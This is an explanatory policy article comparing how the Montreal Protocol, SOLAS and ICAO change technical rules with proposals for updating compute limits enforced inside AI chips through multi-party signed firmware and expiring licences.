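# Updating chip-enforced AI rules: what the Montreal Protocol, SOLAS and ICAO procedures offer as models

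## How treaties change their technical details, and what a chip-enforced rule is

Treaties that regulate a technology usually contain both general promises and technical details, such as ceilings on the production of a chemical, specifications for lifeboats or codes for radio signals. The details go out of date faster, but changing a treaty is ordinarily slow because each state must consent to a change before it binds that state. Some treaties therefore have a quicker procedure for changing the technical details. The treaties on the ozone layer, ship safety and civil aviation have used such procedures for decades, but they differ in how they treat a state that does not want a change.

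An agreement on advanced AI would face the same problem. Researchers have proposed agreements that cap the computation used to train an AI model and build the cap into the chips, so that a new cap would arrive as a software update. The cap would probably need to change before long. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that better algorithms could eventually make even a computation below the original cap dangerous. Someone would then have to lower the cap, and some states would prefer to keep the old one.

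### The default rule

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets the general rules for making, amending and ending treaties. Under article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, following the same rules as for concluding one. In practice this often means a second round of ratification, the formal act by which a state declares itself bound, and in many countries a second vote in parliament. Article 40 gives every contracting state the right to be told of a proposed amendment and to take part in negotiating it. Most importantly here, article 40 also provides that an amendment does not bind an existing party that does not join it.

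A state that declines an amendment remains a party to the old text, which continues to apply between it and the states that accepted the amendment because it is the only text both have joined. A state that joins later normally becomes a party to the amended treaty, but the old text applies between it and the states that declined. Article 41 also allows a few parties to change the treaty among themselves, as long as the treaty does not forbid this, the other parties' rights do not suffer, and the change is compatible with the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

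Binding only the states that accept an amendment protects each state's freedom, but it can split one treaty into two. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003), a guide for treaty drafters, gives an example. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child adopted an amendment that enlarged its supervisory committee from ten experts to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in 2002, but under the convention's text it bound only the states that had accepted it. The committee would have had eighteen members for those states and ten for the others. The parties sensibly avoided this by treating the amendment as binding on everyone, although the text did not provide for that.

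The delay can be a bigger problem than the split. Under older shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had explicitly accepted it. According to *Conventions*, the International Maritime Organization (IMO)'s account of the treaties it looks after, an amendment often needed more acceptances than the original convention had needed to enter into force. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on ship safety, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

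These rules are only defaults, because article 40 of the Vienna Convention applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and article 11 lets states express consent by any means they have agreed on. A state can therefore consent to later changes in advance by joining a treaty that contains a quicker procedure for making them. Under the Charter of the United Nations, for example, an amendment binds every member once two thirds of the members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. The United Nations handbook recommends clauses that bring a change into force for all parties at once, for the sake of clarity, but warns that some states may have difficulty with them under domestic law.

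### Main text and technical annex

Few governments would give that kind of advance consent for a whole treaty, so drafters divide the document into a main text, which holds the basic obligations and is hard to change, and a technical annex, which holds lists, numbers and specifications and can often be changed by a simpler procedure. The reasoning is that a government can safely leave the details to a meeting of experts if it knows that the experts cannot change the basic obligations.

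The division only works if somebody enforces it. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, restricts its annexes to "procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters". The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a more elaborate safeguard. A full amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties and fails if a single party votes against it. Certain parts of the protocol and annexes can be changed more easily if the change is purely administrative or technical. The treaty's Executive Council examines the proposal, and if it recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved for all. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties takes up the proposal and also decides whether it counts as technical.

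Some treaty annexes are hard to change. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, any annex the parties added later, or a change to one, would take effect after six months for every party that had not rejected it by then. But the protocol's two original annexes, A and B, could change only by ordinary amendment. Annex B contained the emission targets of individual countries, and any change to it also required the written consent of the country concerned. The drafters protected the targets in this way because the parties had fought over them. Even an annex that is just a list can be hard to change. The annex to the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism only lists other treaties, yet an addition to it binds only the states that ratify the addition.

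### Three quicker procedures

The three procedures below all rely on advance consent, but they differ in how far they let states opt out. An opt-out here is any lawful way for a state to stay in the treaty without being bound by a particular change.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets its parties change the figures for substances already under control through a decision called an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification. The parties adopt adjustments by consensus or, as a last resort, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. Adding a new substance instead requires an ordinary amendment.

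The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) of 1974 uses tacit acceptance for changes to most of its technical annex. A change takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the governments, or governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object before then. If the objections reach neither threshold, the change binds all governments except those that objected, according to the convention's text in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951).

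The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a group of states elected by all ICAO members, adopts common standards under the 1944 Chicago Convention (United Nations *Treaty Series*, 1948). A state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule is necessary, may keep its own rule but must formally notify ICAO of the departure, called a notified difference.

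| Procedure | Who decides | What silence means | Can a state stay out of a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | Each state for itself | No consent, so no new obligation | Yes, by doing nothing |
| Adjustment (ozone layer) | The parties together, by vote if consensus fails | Makes no difference: the decision binds silent parties too | No, short of leaving the protocol |
| Tacit acceptance (ships) | The governments, a large enough group of which can block the change | Acceptance | Yes, by objecting in time |
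| Notified difference (aviation) | The ICAO Council | Others may expect the state to follow the standard | Yes, by giving notice |

Much of the gain in speed comes from the difference shown in the third column. Under the default rule, a busy or undecided government delays a change by not responding, whereas under tacit acceptance a government that does not respond is bound by the change.

### What a chip-enforced rule would be

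A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of them, and a compute limit caps that number. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, ten thousand such chips running without a pause would take between eleven and twelve days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 28 hours to reach 10^24.

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed building such limits into hardware through a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor. All data and instructions to and from the chip would pass through this processor, which could block them. The processor's ruleset would determine which computations the chip may run. The parties to an agreement could replace the ruleset with an update carrying the required cryptographic signatures.

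Two rules will serve as examples. The first is a compute limit, which stops chips from being used in any training run above 10^25 FLOP. The second is a permitted-use rule, which limits chips in a data centre built for running finished models to approved work of that kind and prevents them from being used to train new ones. Aarne and Petrie discuss both, and add that a compute limit could exempt models that pass certain safety checks.

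Under an ordinary treaty, a state continues to choose whether to comply. A government that has promised to keep training runs below a limit can pass a law, send inspectors and punish offenders, or it can let a favoured laboratory exceed the limit. Other states find out afterwards, if at all, and then decide how to respond. Shipping rules work the same way, because IMO has no power to enforce its conventions and depends on governments to do so. Chips would not necessarily change this. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the chips would only supply evidence of what they had computed, and a state could still break the rules and face retaliation.

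A chip-enforced rule removes the choice of whether to comply, because the chip won't carry out a prohibited operation. Petrie and colleagues think prevention is especially valuable where a single violation could do irreparable damage or leave nobody able to punish it. Aarne and Petrie consider it a major advantage that no state could suddenly abandon the agreement. A state able to make its own advanced chips could still leave by producing chips without the mechanism, but this would take time, giving other states a chance to react.

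The Vienna Convention determines what a state owes to others, on the assumption that the state itself will then comply or fail to comply. With chip enforcement, a state might lawfully decline an amendment, or withdraw from the treaty altogether, and still own data centres full of chips that apply the rule it has rejected. A legal right to opt out would be worth little unless the ruleset also allowed for it.

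A chip-enforced rule holds only as long as the hardware resists tampering. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could secretly find a way around the mechanism, then refuse to sign any further change while its rivals remain restricted. Rules about permitted uses also look harder to enforce than compute limits, because whether a computation is malicious often depends on what people later do with the result, which a chip cannot observe.

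No international regime enforces AI rules through chips. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues expected the research and development to take several years. The prototype being built at the time used off-the-shelf components costing less than $5,000 per unit, and its builders did not intend it to meet all of the design's security requirements. Applying the treaties' long-established legal procedures to chips is still only a proposal.

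### An example with 60 parties

An example with invented figures makes the procedures easier to compare. Suppose that 60 states have a treaty that limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP, and that their AI chips enforce it. The parties are considering a proposal to lower the limit to 10^24. State A, which opposes the change, holds 45% of the parties' AI computing capacity, and state B holds 25%. The other 58 states share the remaining 30%, or about half a per cent each on average. A is only one of 60 parties but holds nearly half of the computing capacity the treaty regulates, and any real agreement would have to deal with a similar tension.

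Under the default rule, if everyone except A ratifies, the lower limit binds 59 of the 60 parties but covers only 55% of the computing capacity. A may still train models with ten times as much computation as anyone else. B's obligation to A is to keep to the old limit, since that is the text they have in common, but its obligation to the other 58 parties is to keep to the new one. Because every training run has to satisfy both obligations, B must keep to the lower limit while A exceeds it. B may well decide not to ratify either, and the new limit would then cover only 30% of the capacity.

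That is the legal outcome, but how A's chips would behave depends on whose signatures an update needs and on what happens to a chip if its owner never installs the update.

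## How a rule inside an AI chip is updated

Phones and laptops normally accept new firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware, only if the manufacturer has signed it cryptographically. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adapts this method to AI chips that several states govern together. The main change is that an update needs signatures from several parties, so that no single party can impose a rule on everybody's chips.

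### Counting the signatures

Each authorised signer signs with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip's secure processor holds the matching public keys, which can be used to check a signature but not to produce one.

When an update arrives, the processor first computes its hash, a short string of digits calculated from the whole file. Changing a single digit of a compute limit changes the hash. The signers sign the hash, so each signature is valid for one exact text. The processor then checks the attached signatures one by one against the public keys, skipping any from a party that is not on its list or that it has already counted. It accepts the update once it has found k valid signatures from different signers, and rejects it if it runs out of signatures first.

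Suppose five parties, P, Q, R, S and T, may sign an update and any four of them are enough, so n = 5 and k = 4. An update that lowers the compute limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP arrives with six signatures.

| Signature | Result of the check | Valid signers so far |
|---|---|---|
| P | Valid | 1 |
| Q | Valid | 2 |
| Q again | Skipped, already counted | 2 |
| X | Skipped, not on the list | 2 |
| R | Valid | 3 |
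| S, for an earlier draft with a different limit | Invalid, the hash does not match | 3 |

The chip rejects the update, even though five different parties have signed something. If S now signs the final text, the count reaches four and the chip accepts the update, even if T has never seen the proposal. Blocking an update in this configuration takes two refusals, and in general it takes n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie start from a stricter arrangement in which a few major states or blocs, the approvers, must all sign, which gives each of them a veto.

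T's chips carry the same list of keys as everyone else's, so they will accept the new limit if somebody loads it. The check also does not depend on whether any of the signing states has ratified the change. A parliament may take years to ratify a treaty amendment, but the official who holds the government's key could approve a chip update in an afternoon. A treaty would therefore need its own rules on when a government may use its key.

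Signatures are good evidence of consent because anyone with a state's public key can confirm that the state signed. Showing that a state did not sign something is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the state's private key. Without such evidence, a state could secretly sign two conflicting versions of a rule, one for its rivals' chips and another for some of its own. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping each private key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs, but they leave the details to further research.

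### Different changes, different majorities

Different changes can require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a value in a parameter file within a preset range might need only a smaller majority. In the example, the parties could let any three of the five move the compute limit between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and require four signatures for everything else. Lowering the limit to 10^24 would then take three signatures, while lowering it to 5 × 10^23 or exempting military data centres would take four.

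This resembles the division between a treaty's main text and its technical annex. But treaty parties can argue about whether a change is merely technical, whereas a chip would only compare two numbers. The political argument would come earlier, when the parties set the range. A range from 10^24 to 10^26 would let a bare majority change the limit by a factor of a hundred, which some states would surely find too much. But a narrow range could soon be out of date. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the computation used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, even a hundredfold range would cover only a little over three years of growth.

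### Changing who signs

An update can also change the rules for accepting later updates, by adding or removing signers or by changing how many of them must approve (k). Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware should be able to do, describes this as a quorum that can change the quorum. His reason is that one government or a small group could start the scheme, and others could gain a say later without anyone having to make new chips.

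The same feature would also let P, Q, R and S push T out by signing an update that deletes T's key from the list. Under the default rule of treaty law, T could decline such an amendment and keep its rights under the old text, but here its own chips would stop recognising its signature. Requiring all five signatures for any change to the list or to k would protect against this, but any one of the five could then keep newcomers out for good.

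Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to permanently restrict what later updates may do, so that states can credibly promise not to use the system in certain ways. Petrie and Aarne agree that this could be useful, but it would require a part of the ruleset's logic that nobody can modify afterwards, so the parties would have to get that part right the first time.

### No way back to the old rule

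Each firmware version has a number. A chip with rollback protection will run only versions whose number is higher than a value stored in its secure memory, so it cannot return to an older set of rules. Without this protection, a data centre owner could install the new limit, use the chips to confirm to other states that it is in force, and then restore the old limit for the next training run.

Suppose version 7 sets the limit at 10^25 and version 8 lowers it to 10^24. If the parties later decide that version 8 was too strict, they have to sign a version 9 that restores the old limit. A repeal therefore needs as many signatures as a new rule.

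As a side effect, rollback protection gives states a reason to delay updates. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could quietly postpone an update until its rivals had installed it. The rivals could not return to the earlier version, and the state that waited would be the only one still able to break the new rule.

### Evidence or enforcement

The simplest way to distribute an update is to publish it with its signatures and let the owners of the chips install it when they like. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient if the chips only have to attest, which means producing a signed certificate of what they have computed and under which rules. A chip still on version 7 can produce a certificate only for version 7, so other governments notice the old number, or the missing certificate, and can respond. If the chips have to enforce the new limit, voluntary updates fail because an owner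 who dislikes the limit can choose not to install the update.

A verification-based agreement needs chips only to provide evidence, whereas a ruleset-based agreement needs them to enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie see advantages in both. Under verification, states keep large numbers of chips that are physically capable of forbidden training, so if the agreement collapsed, they could all start that training immediately. A ruleset would prevent this. It might also let governments stop tracking most chips, although they would still need some inspections to deter tampering. The two approaches can be combined. For example, chips might block the most dangerous training while states share test results for other powerful models whose safety cannot be assessed on a chip.

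Aarne and Petrie compare the stability of the two types with a simple model. Two rival states each get a value of 1 from keeping the agreement. If one breaks it, a race follows. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth nothing, and with probability d the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Let p be the chance that the state that broke the agreement wins, provided there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement then pays only if

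W × (1 − d) × p > 1.

With the illustrative values W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, p would have to be above roughly 0.74. Verification should keep p near one half, because other states can detect a violation and respond quickly. Under a ruleset, p could be much higher for a state that got around the chips' defences, since its rivals would still be bound. Enforcement by chips is therefore more stable than verification only if the hardware is very hard to break.

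These numbers deserve little weight. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.56, not far above an even chance. The model also treats losing to a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe for everyone. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and could make breaking the agreement look less tempting than it is.

### Licences that expire

A ruleset-based agreement has to make owners install updates they do not want, and the proposed way to do this is a licence that runs out. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a basic form, in which the licence is a small signed file with its own serial number that names one chip and grants it a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The chip checks that it has not used the licence before, adds the cycles to its allowance and halts when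 the allowance is gone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the chip could instead continue at reduced capacity.

Petrie and Aarne add a minimum version number to the licence. The secure processor then blocks the chip if the chip has gone too long without a new licence or is running a version below the licence's minimum.

Suppose licences last 90 days. The parties approve version 8 on 1 March, and every licence issued from that day requires it. An owner who obtained a licence on 28 February can keep running version 7 until 29 May. In that time, the cluster of ten thousand chips described earlier could finish seven training runs at the old limit. After that, the owner must install version 8, with its lower limit, or stop using the chips.

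Petrie and Aarne also use three months as their example. If owners needed a new licence that often, they could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make more work for owners, and a missed delivery would stop a data centre sooner. Aarne and Petrie, who put the expiry date in the update itself, suggest about one month for the earliest versions, so that bugs can be fixed quickly. The period could grow as the software matures and shrink again if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed updating more often.

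An owner can also delay an update beyond a single licence period. The 2024 design would ideally let a chip store several licences to avoid interruptions, but each stored licence would postpone the date by which the owner must update. If the chip measures time by counting its own cycles, an owner could secretly leave it idle and save the unused licence time for later. Petrie and Aarne think usage reports might deal with this, and a secure clock would avoid the problem.

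Licences do not require an internet connection, so data centres that keep their chips offline for security can still receive them. A data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, could bring licences in without letting data out.

Dalrymple would like far faster updates, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. In ten minutes the same ten thousand chips would perform 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the old limit, so an update could stop a dangerous training run long before it finished. But no government can consider a legal text in ten minutes, so each would have to give someone standing authority to use its key. States would presumably want to restrict that authority to emergencies. An ordinary reduction in the compute limit can probably wait for the next quarterly licence.

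His other criteria protect both the owner of the hardware and the authority that governs it. The owner must be able to trust that no future update will use the chip for covert surveillance, and that nobody has a secret way to shut it down. Any restriction must follow from an openly disclosed policy. The authority must be able to rely on those restrictions even if a foreign government helps the owner try to defeat them. This criterion is probably the hardest to meet, because in an international agreement the owner may well be a government with its own laboratories and intelligence services.

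Under expiring licences, an owner who ignores a chip update loses the use of the chip, or at best can run only the minimum computations that a baseline ruleset permits. If the signers could not agree on any renewal, every chip might lock down at once.

### What exists in 2026

Some chips already on the market have parts of this mechanism. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at manufacture, checks at startup that its firmware has a valid signature, and can attest to its configuration. It also has counters that track floating-point operations. In effect, such a chip already accepts updates signed by the manufacturer alone (n = 1 and k = 1).

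These features protect customers' data and were not built to restrain the chip's owner. The counters are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. That is a serious gap for a treaty, because a state that wanted to escape the limit would have the chips in its own buildings. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. On a chip without defences against this, the check can pass even though the signature is false, and the chip could then run the new firmware even if every government had refused to sign it.

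The parts that a treaty would need are less advanced. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". FlexHEG, tamper-resistant on-chip metering of computation, and hardware-enforced licensing were all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari gave the lowest rating to a mechanism, closely related to k-of-n approval, that requires several parties to sign before a large training run can start. Nobody has built a prototype of it, and it is still unclear who would choose the signatories or what should happen when one fails to respond.

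Progress on FlexHEG seems slower than its supporters hoped. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 if research and development were well coordinated. An early prototype existed by April 2025, but it relied on measurements of a chip's power use, far short of a sealed processor that can block a computation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a different approach for future chips, also only a design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. According to Ansari, every block would need a valid licence to keep its part of the chip working, and ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.

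Even a finished design would take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the mechanism into all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Adding components to existing chips might take only two to four years but would be somewhat less secure. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade, but that now looks out of reach.

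Most proposals for international AI agreements do not rely on expiring licences. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include some form of kill switch, and only three include licences enforced through firmware.

Existing laws are further behind. Ansari finds that rules based on computing thresholds, including those in the European Union's AI Act, depend on figures developers report themselves. The US Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms for exported AI chips, but its purpose is to stop smuggling. It was still a bill in mid-November 2026, when Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Congress might include it in the annual defence act. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told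 him the company could implement chip tracking, although the industry's association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible".

A House committee passed a version of the bill in March. Its text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes periodic audits where the chips are used, so an exporter might be able to comply without changing the chip. The mechanism must reveal whether a chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination, but it doesn't limit what the chip computes.

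## Binding majority decisions: the Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Because the science was still developing when governments signed it in 1987, they included a procedure, now in article 2(9), for changing the limits by a decision that binds every party, including those that voted against it.

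### From assessment to binding figure

Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an adjustment must be based on an expert assessment. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the control measures at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They appoint expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. The treaty's secretariat must then send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it.

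At the meeting, the parties may vote only after every effort at consensus has failed. The required two-thirds majority and the separate majorities of developing countries and other parties are calculated only from the states present and voting.

The Secretary-General of the United Nations, who handles the treaty's formal notices as its depositary, then informs all parties of the decision. The new figures take effect six months after the date of this notice, unless the parties have chosen another date. Under international law, a state that voted no has no further chance to object. Domestic courts may take a different view, and in 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce another type of decision by the parties as American law.

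In 1987, the second part of the voting rule required the two thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so a few large consumers acting together could block any change. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), the parties replaced this consumption test with the two separate majorities. This gave developing countries, which used much less of these chemicals, a veto as a group, and gave the richer countries one too. The same amendment created a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. The two changes make sense together, since a poor country has more reason to accept majority decisions if its group can block those it opposes and others help pay for compliance.

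### What an adjustment can change

The parties can adjust the numbers used to compare chemicals. Each controlled substance has an ozone-depleting potential, which measures the damage it does relative to a common CFC with a value of 1. A state multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its potential and adds up the results within a group. Ten tonnes of halon-1301, a fire-fighting gas with a value of 10, count as 100. Since 2016, the parties have also been able to adjust the global warming potentials the protocol uses for some substances. A compute limit would probably need similar conversion factors, for instance to decide how many operations on 8-bit numbers count as one operation on 16-bit numbers.

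The parties can also adjust the scope, amount and timing of cuts in production and consumption, and this power has proved very large. The deepest CFC cut in the original text of the *Montreal Protocol* was to half the 1986 level of consumption, and it would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Later adjustments lowered the limit for developed countries to zero from 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. A government that had ratified a promise to halve its use of CFCs then had to end it, without ratifying anything new.

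Adjustments can also loosen the rules. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) records changes agreed in Quito that allowed small amounts of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group of chemicals the parties were phasing out, to be used for more purposes. The new uses included servicing old fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns.

An adjustment cannot bring a new substance under control. That takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1997, the parties used both procedures at the same meeting. The United Nations (1997) announced the adjustments and the amendment in a single notice, but only the adjustments would take effect for every party six months later. By September 2007, 157 of the protocol's 191 parties had ratified the 1997 amendment, according to the *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) from the Earth Negotiations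 Bulletin, a daily reporting service for environmental negotiations. Only 132 had ratified the next amendment, adopted in Beijing in 1999.

The most recent amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in air conditioners and refrigerators. HFCs do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties had to amend the treaty to control them. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of detailed negotiations that ended after an all-night sitting. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications and had them more than a year before it entered into force on 1 January 2019. But by 18 November 2026, only 176 of 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Algeria, Libya and Sudan were among the 22 that had not.

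A state that stays out of an amendment faces trade restrictions. Article 4 treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance as a non-party for trade in that substance. Once the relevant trade provision is in force, the other parties must ban imports of the substance from that state and exports to it. A state that ratifies also exposes itself to later changes, because the parties can then change its HFC schedule by adjustment. It can decline the whole category at the start, but once it has accepted the category it cannot refuse a new figure.

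An AI treaty on this model would put a compute limit in the adjustable part and require an amendment for a new kind of rule, such as one on permitted uses. Whether a compute limit should be adjustable in the same way as production cuts is a separate question. If it should, the drafters would still have to decide how far an adjustment may go. A word-for-word copy of the Montreal clause would let the parties lower a limit of 10^25 FLOP to zero.

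### Four adjustments and their dates

The adjustments agreed in Vienna in 1995 show the usual timing. On 7 December, the parties lowered the ceiling on HCFCs for developed countries by cutting the allowance based on past CFC use from 3.1% to 2.8% of each country's 1989 CFC consumption. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) records that the depositary sent out its notice on 5 February 1996 and that the new figure took effect on 5 August, eight months after adoption. For methyl bromide, a pesticide listed in a different annex, the parties chose a later date, 1 January 1997. They also lowered its listed ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6.

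The parties agreed on a bigger change in 2007. The Vienna schedule had required developing countries to freeze their consumption of HCFCs in 2016 at the 2015 level, and end it by 2040. This gave them little reason to limit consumption before the freeze, since consuming more in 2015 would raise their ceiling. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I* changed the baseline to the average of 2009 and 2010 and started the freeze in 2013. It then required cuts of 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025. It also moved the phase-out date from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance until 2040, mostly for servicing existing equipment.

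The depositary then gave notice on 14 November 2007, according to the United Nations' *Proposition de corrections d'ajustements au protocole susmentionné* (2009), a correction to the Chinese text. Six months from then was 14 May 2008. The first adjustments, from London in 1990, took about as long, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

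| Meeting | Adopted | In force | Example of what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | Faster cuts in CFCs |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | Lower ceiling on HCFCs |
| Montreal | 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | Earlier end to HCFCs |
| Quito | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | More permitted uses of HCFCs |

All four took between seven and nine months from adoption to entry into force, in addition to the six months' notice before the meeting and the time the experts need. This is fast for a treaty but slow for AI. If the computation used to train leading systems keeps doubling about every six months, as Ansari estimates, it would more than double between the proposal of a new limit and the day the limit took effect.

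### A vote that nobody seems to have used

The parties appear never to have needed a vote on an adjustment. The official texts of the adjustments in the table mention no vote, and the 2007 decision begins with the words "The Parties agree". When the parties have disagreed, they have usually kept negotiating.

Methyl bromide is the best example. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical" uses without a feasible alternative. In 2003, the parties could not agree on how much to exempt, so they called an extraordinary meeting, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin described as unprecedented. It met in March 2004 and settled the exemptions for 2005 only. That November, the parties failed to finish the exemptions for 2006 and called a second extraordinary meeting. The exemptions were ordinary decisions, not adjustments. In 2005, however, the European Community also proposed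 an adjustment to the methyl bromide schedule for developing countries, and the parties deferred it.

It's unclear whether the European proposal would have won a vote. If not, the voting rule made no difference. If so, the parties preferred delay to outvoting some of their members. In either case, the majority rule has never been tested against a large state determined to refuse.

The possibility of a majority vote can influence a negotiation even if no vote is held. A state that expects to be outvoted does better to ask for a longer timetable or a narrow exemption while the others still want consensus, whereas a state that could block the proposal alone could demand much more for its agreement. This may be why the parties have been able to reach consensus on adjustments, though the record can't prove it.

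### Why nobody gains by holding out

The best argument for binding adjustments is that they remove the reward for refusing a change. When a change binds only the states that ratify it, a state that stays out can keep its old limit while its competitors cut back. It benefits from their restraint and may even take their customers. Other states expect this and hesitate to ratify, as B might in the example of the 60 parties.

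An adjustment replaces the old figure for every party on the same day. A state therefore doesn't have to worry that accepting a stricter limit will put it at a disadvantage against other parties, and it gains nothing by waiting. Article 18 also rules out reservations, the formal statements states sometimes use to exclude part of a treaty when they join it.

Binding adjustments also make it easier to begin with a weak agreement. In *Climate action whose time is here*, Zaelke and Osho (2026) recall that Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN's environment programme, described the protocol in 2006 as a "start and strengthen" agreement. It began with limited cuts, and governments accepted more demanding ones as they gained experience. If each stricter limit had required a new round of ratification, the parties would have had to push much harder for a strict limit in the first text. Being able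 to start with a weak limit and adjust it is a serious advantage for AI rules, because nobody knows which limit will be right in five years.

Companies also benefit from knowing that a limit will apply everywhere. Zaelke and Osho argue that binding schedules gave industry the confidence to invest in alternatives. A manufacturer is more likely to build a factory for a new refrigerant if its competitors will have to give up the old one too.

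### Money, exemptions and substitutes

Critics can reply that the voting rule had little to do with the protocol's success. Governments accepted the adjustments because they had negotiated them by consensus, the treaty made exceptions for difficult cases, rich countries paid poor ones to comply, and industry could switch to other chemicals. An AI treaty might copy article 2(9) and have none of these advantages.

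There is plenty of evidence for this view, since states that would have been hurt most by a uniform rule often had a different one. Several of the protocol's bans allow essential or critical uses, and the limits on methyl bromide exclude its use for quarantine. Developing countries could generally delay the early cuts by ten years. The protocol also allows an HFC exemption for countries with very high temperatures, where some alternatives may work less well.

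Money mattered at least as much. The Multilateral Fund, which the richer parties finance, pays the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries. By 2007, it had received pledges of more than $2 billion. In that year's negotiations on HCFCs, Brazil and Colombia tied a faster phase-out to sufficient funding, and China cited a lack of alternative technologies and the economic damage. Under article 5, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations because funding or technology transfer has been inadequate. The parties may not then start non-compliance procedures against it until they have discussed the matter at their next meeting.

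The parties still argue about the amount. Before their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's technical panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to another allAfrica report. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. It calls this adequate, but the amount is 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate.

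Defenders of the model rightly point out that replacements for CFCs were neither obvious nor cheap in 1987, and that the prospect of binding cuts helped to create a market for them. The HFC controls were easier in this respect, since substitutes already existed for many uses by 2016. The drafters of an AI treaty could also include counterparts to the protocol's exemptions and fund. For example, they could exempt medical research from a compute limit, or give states that accept lower limits access to computing capacity elsewhere.

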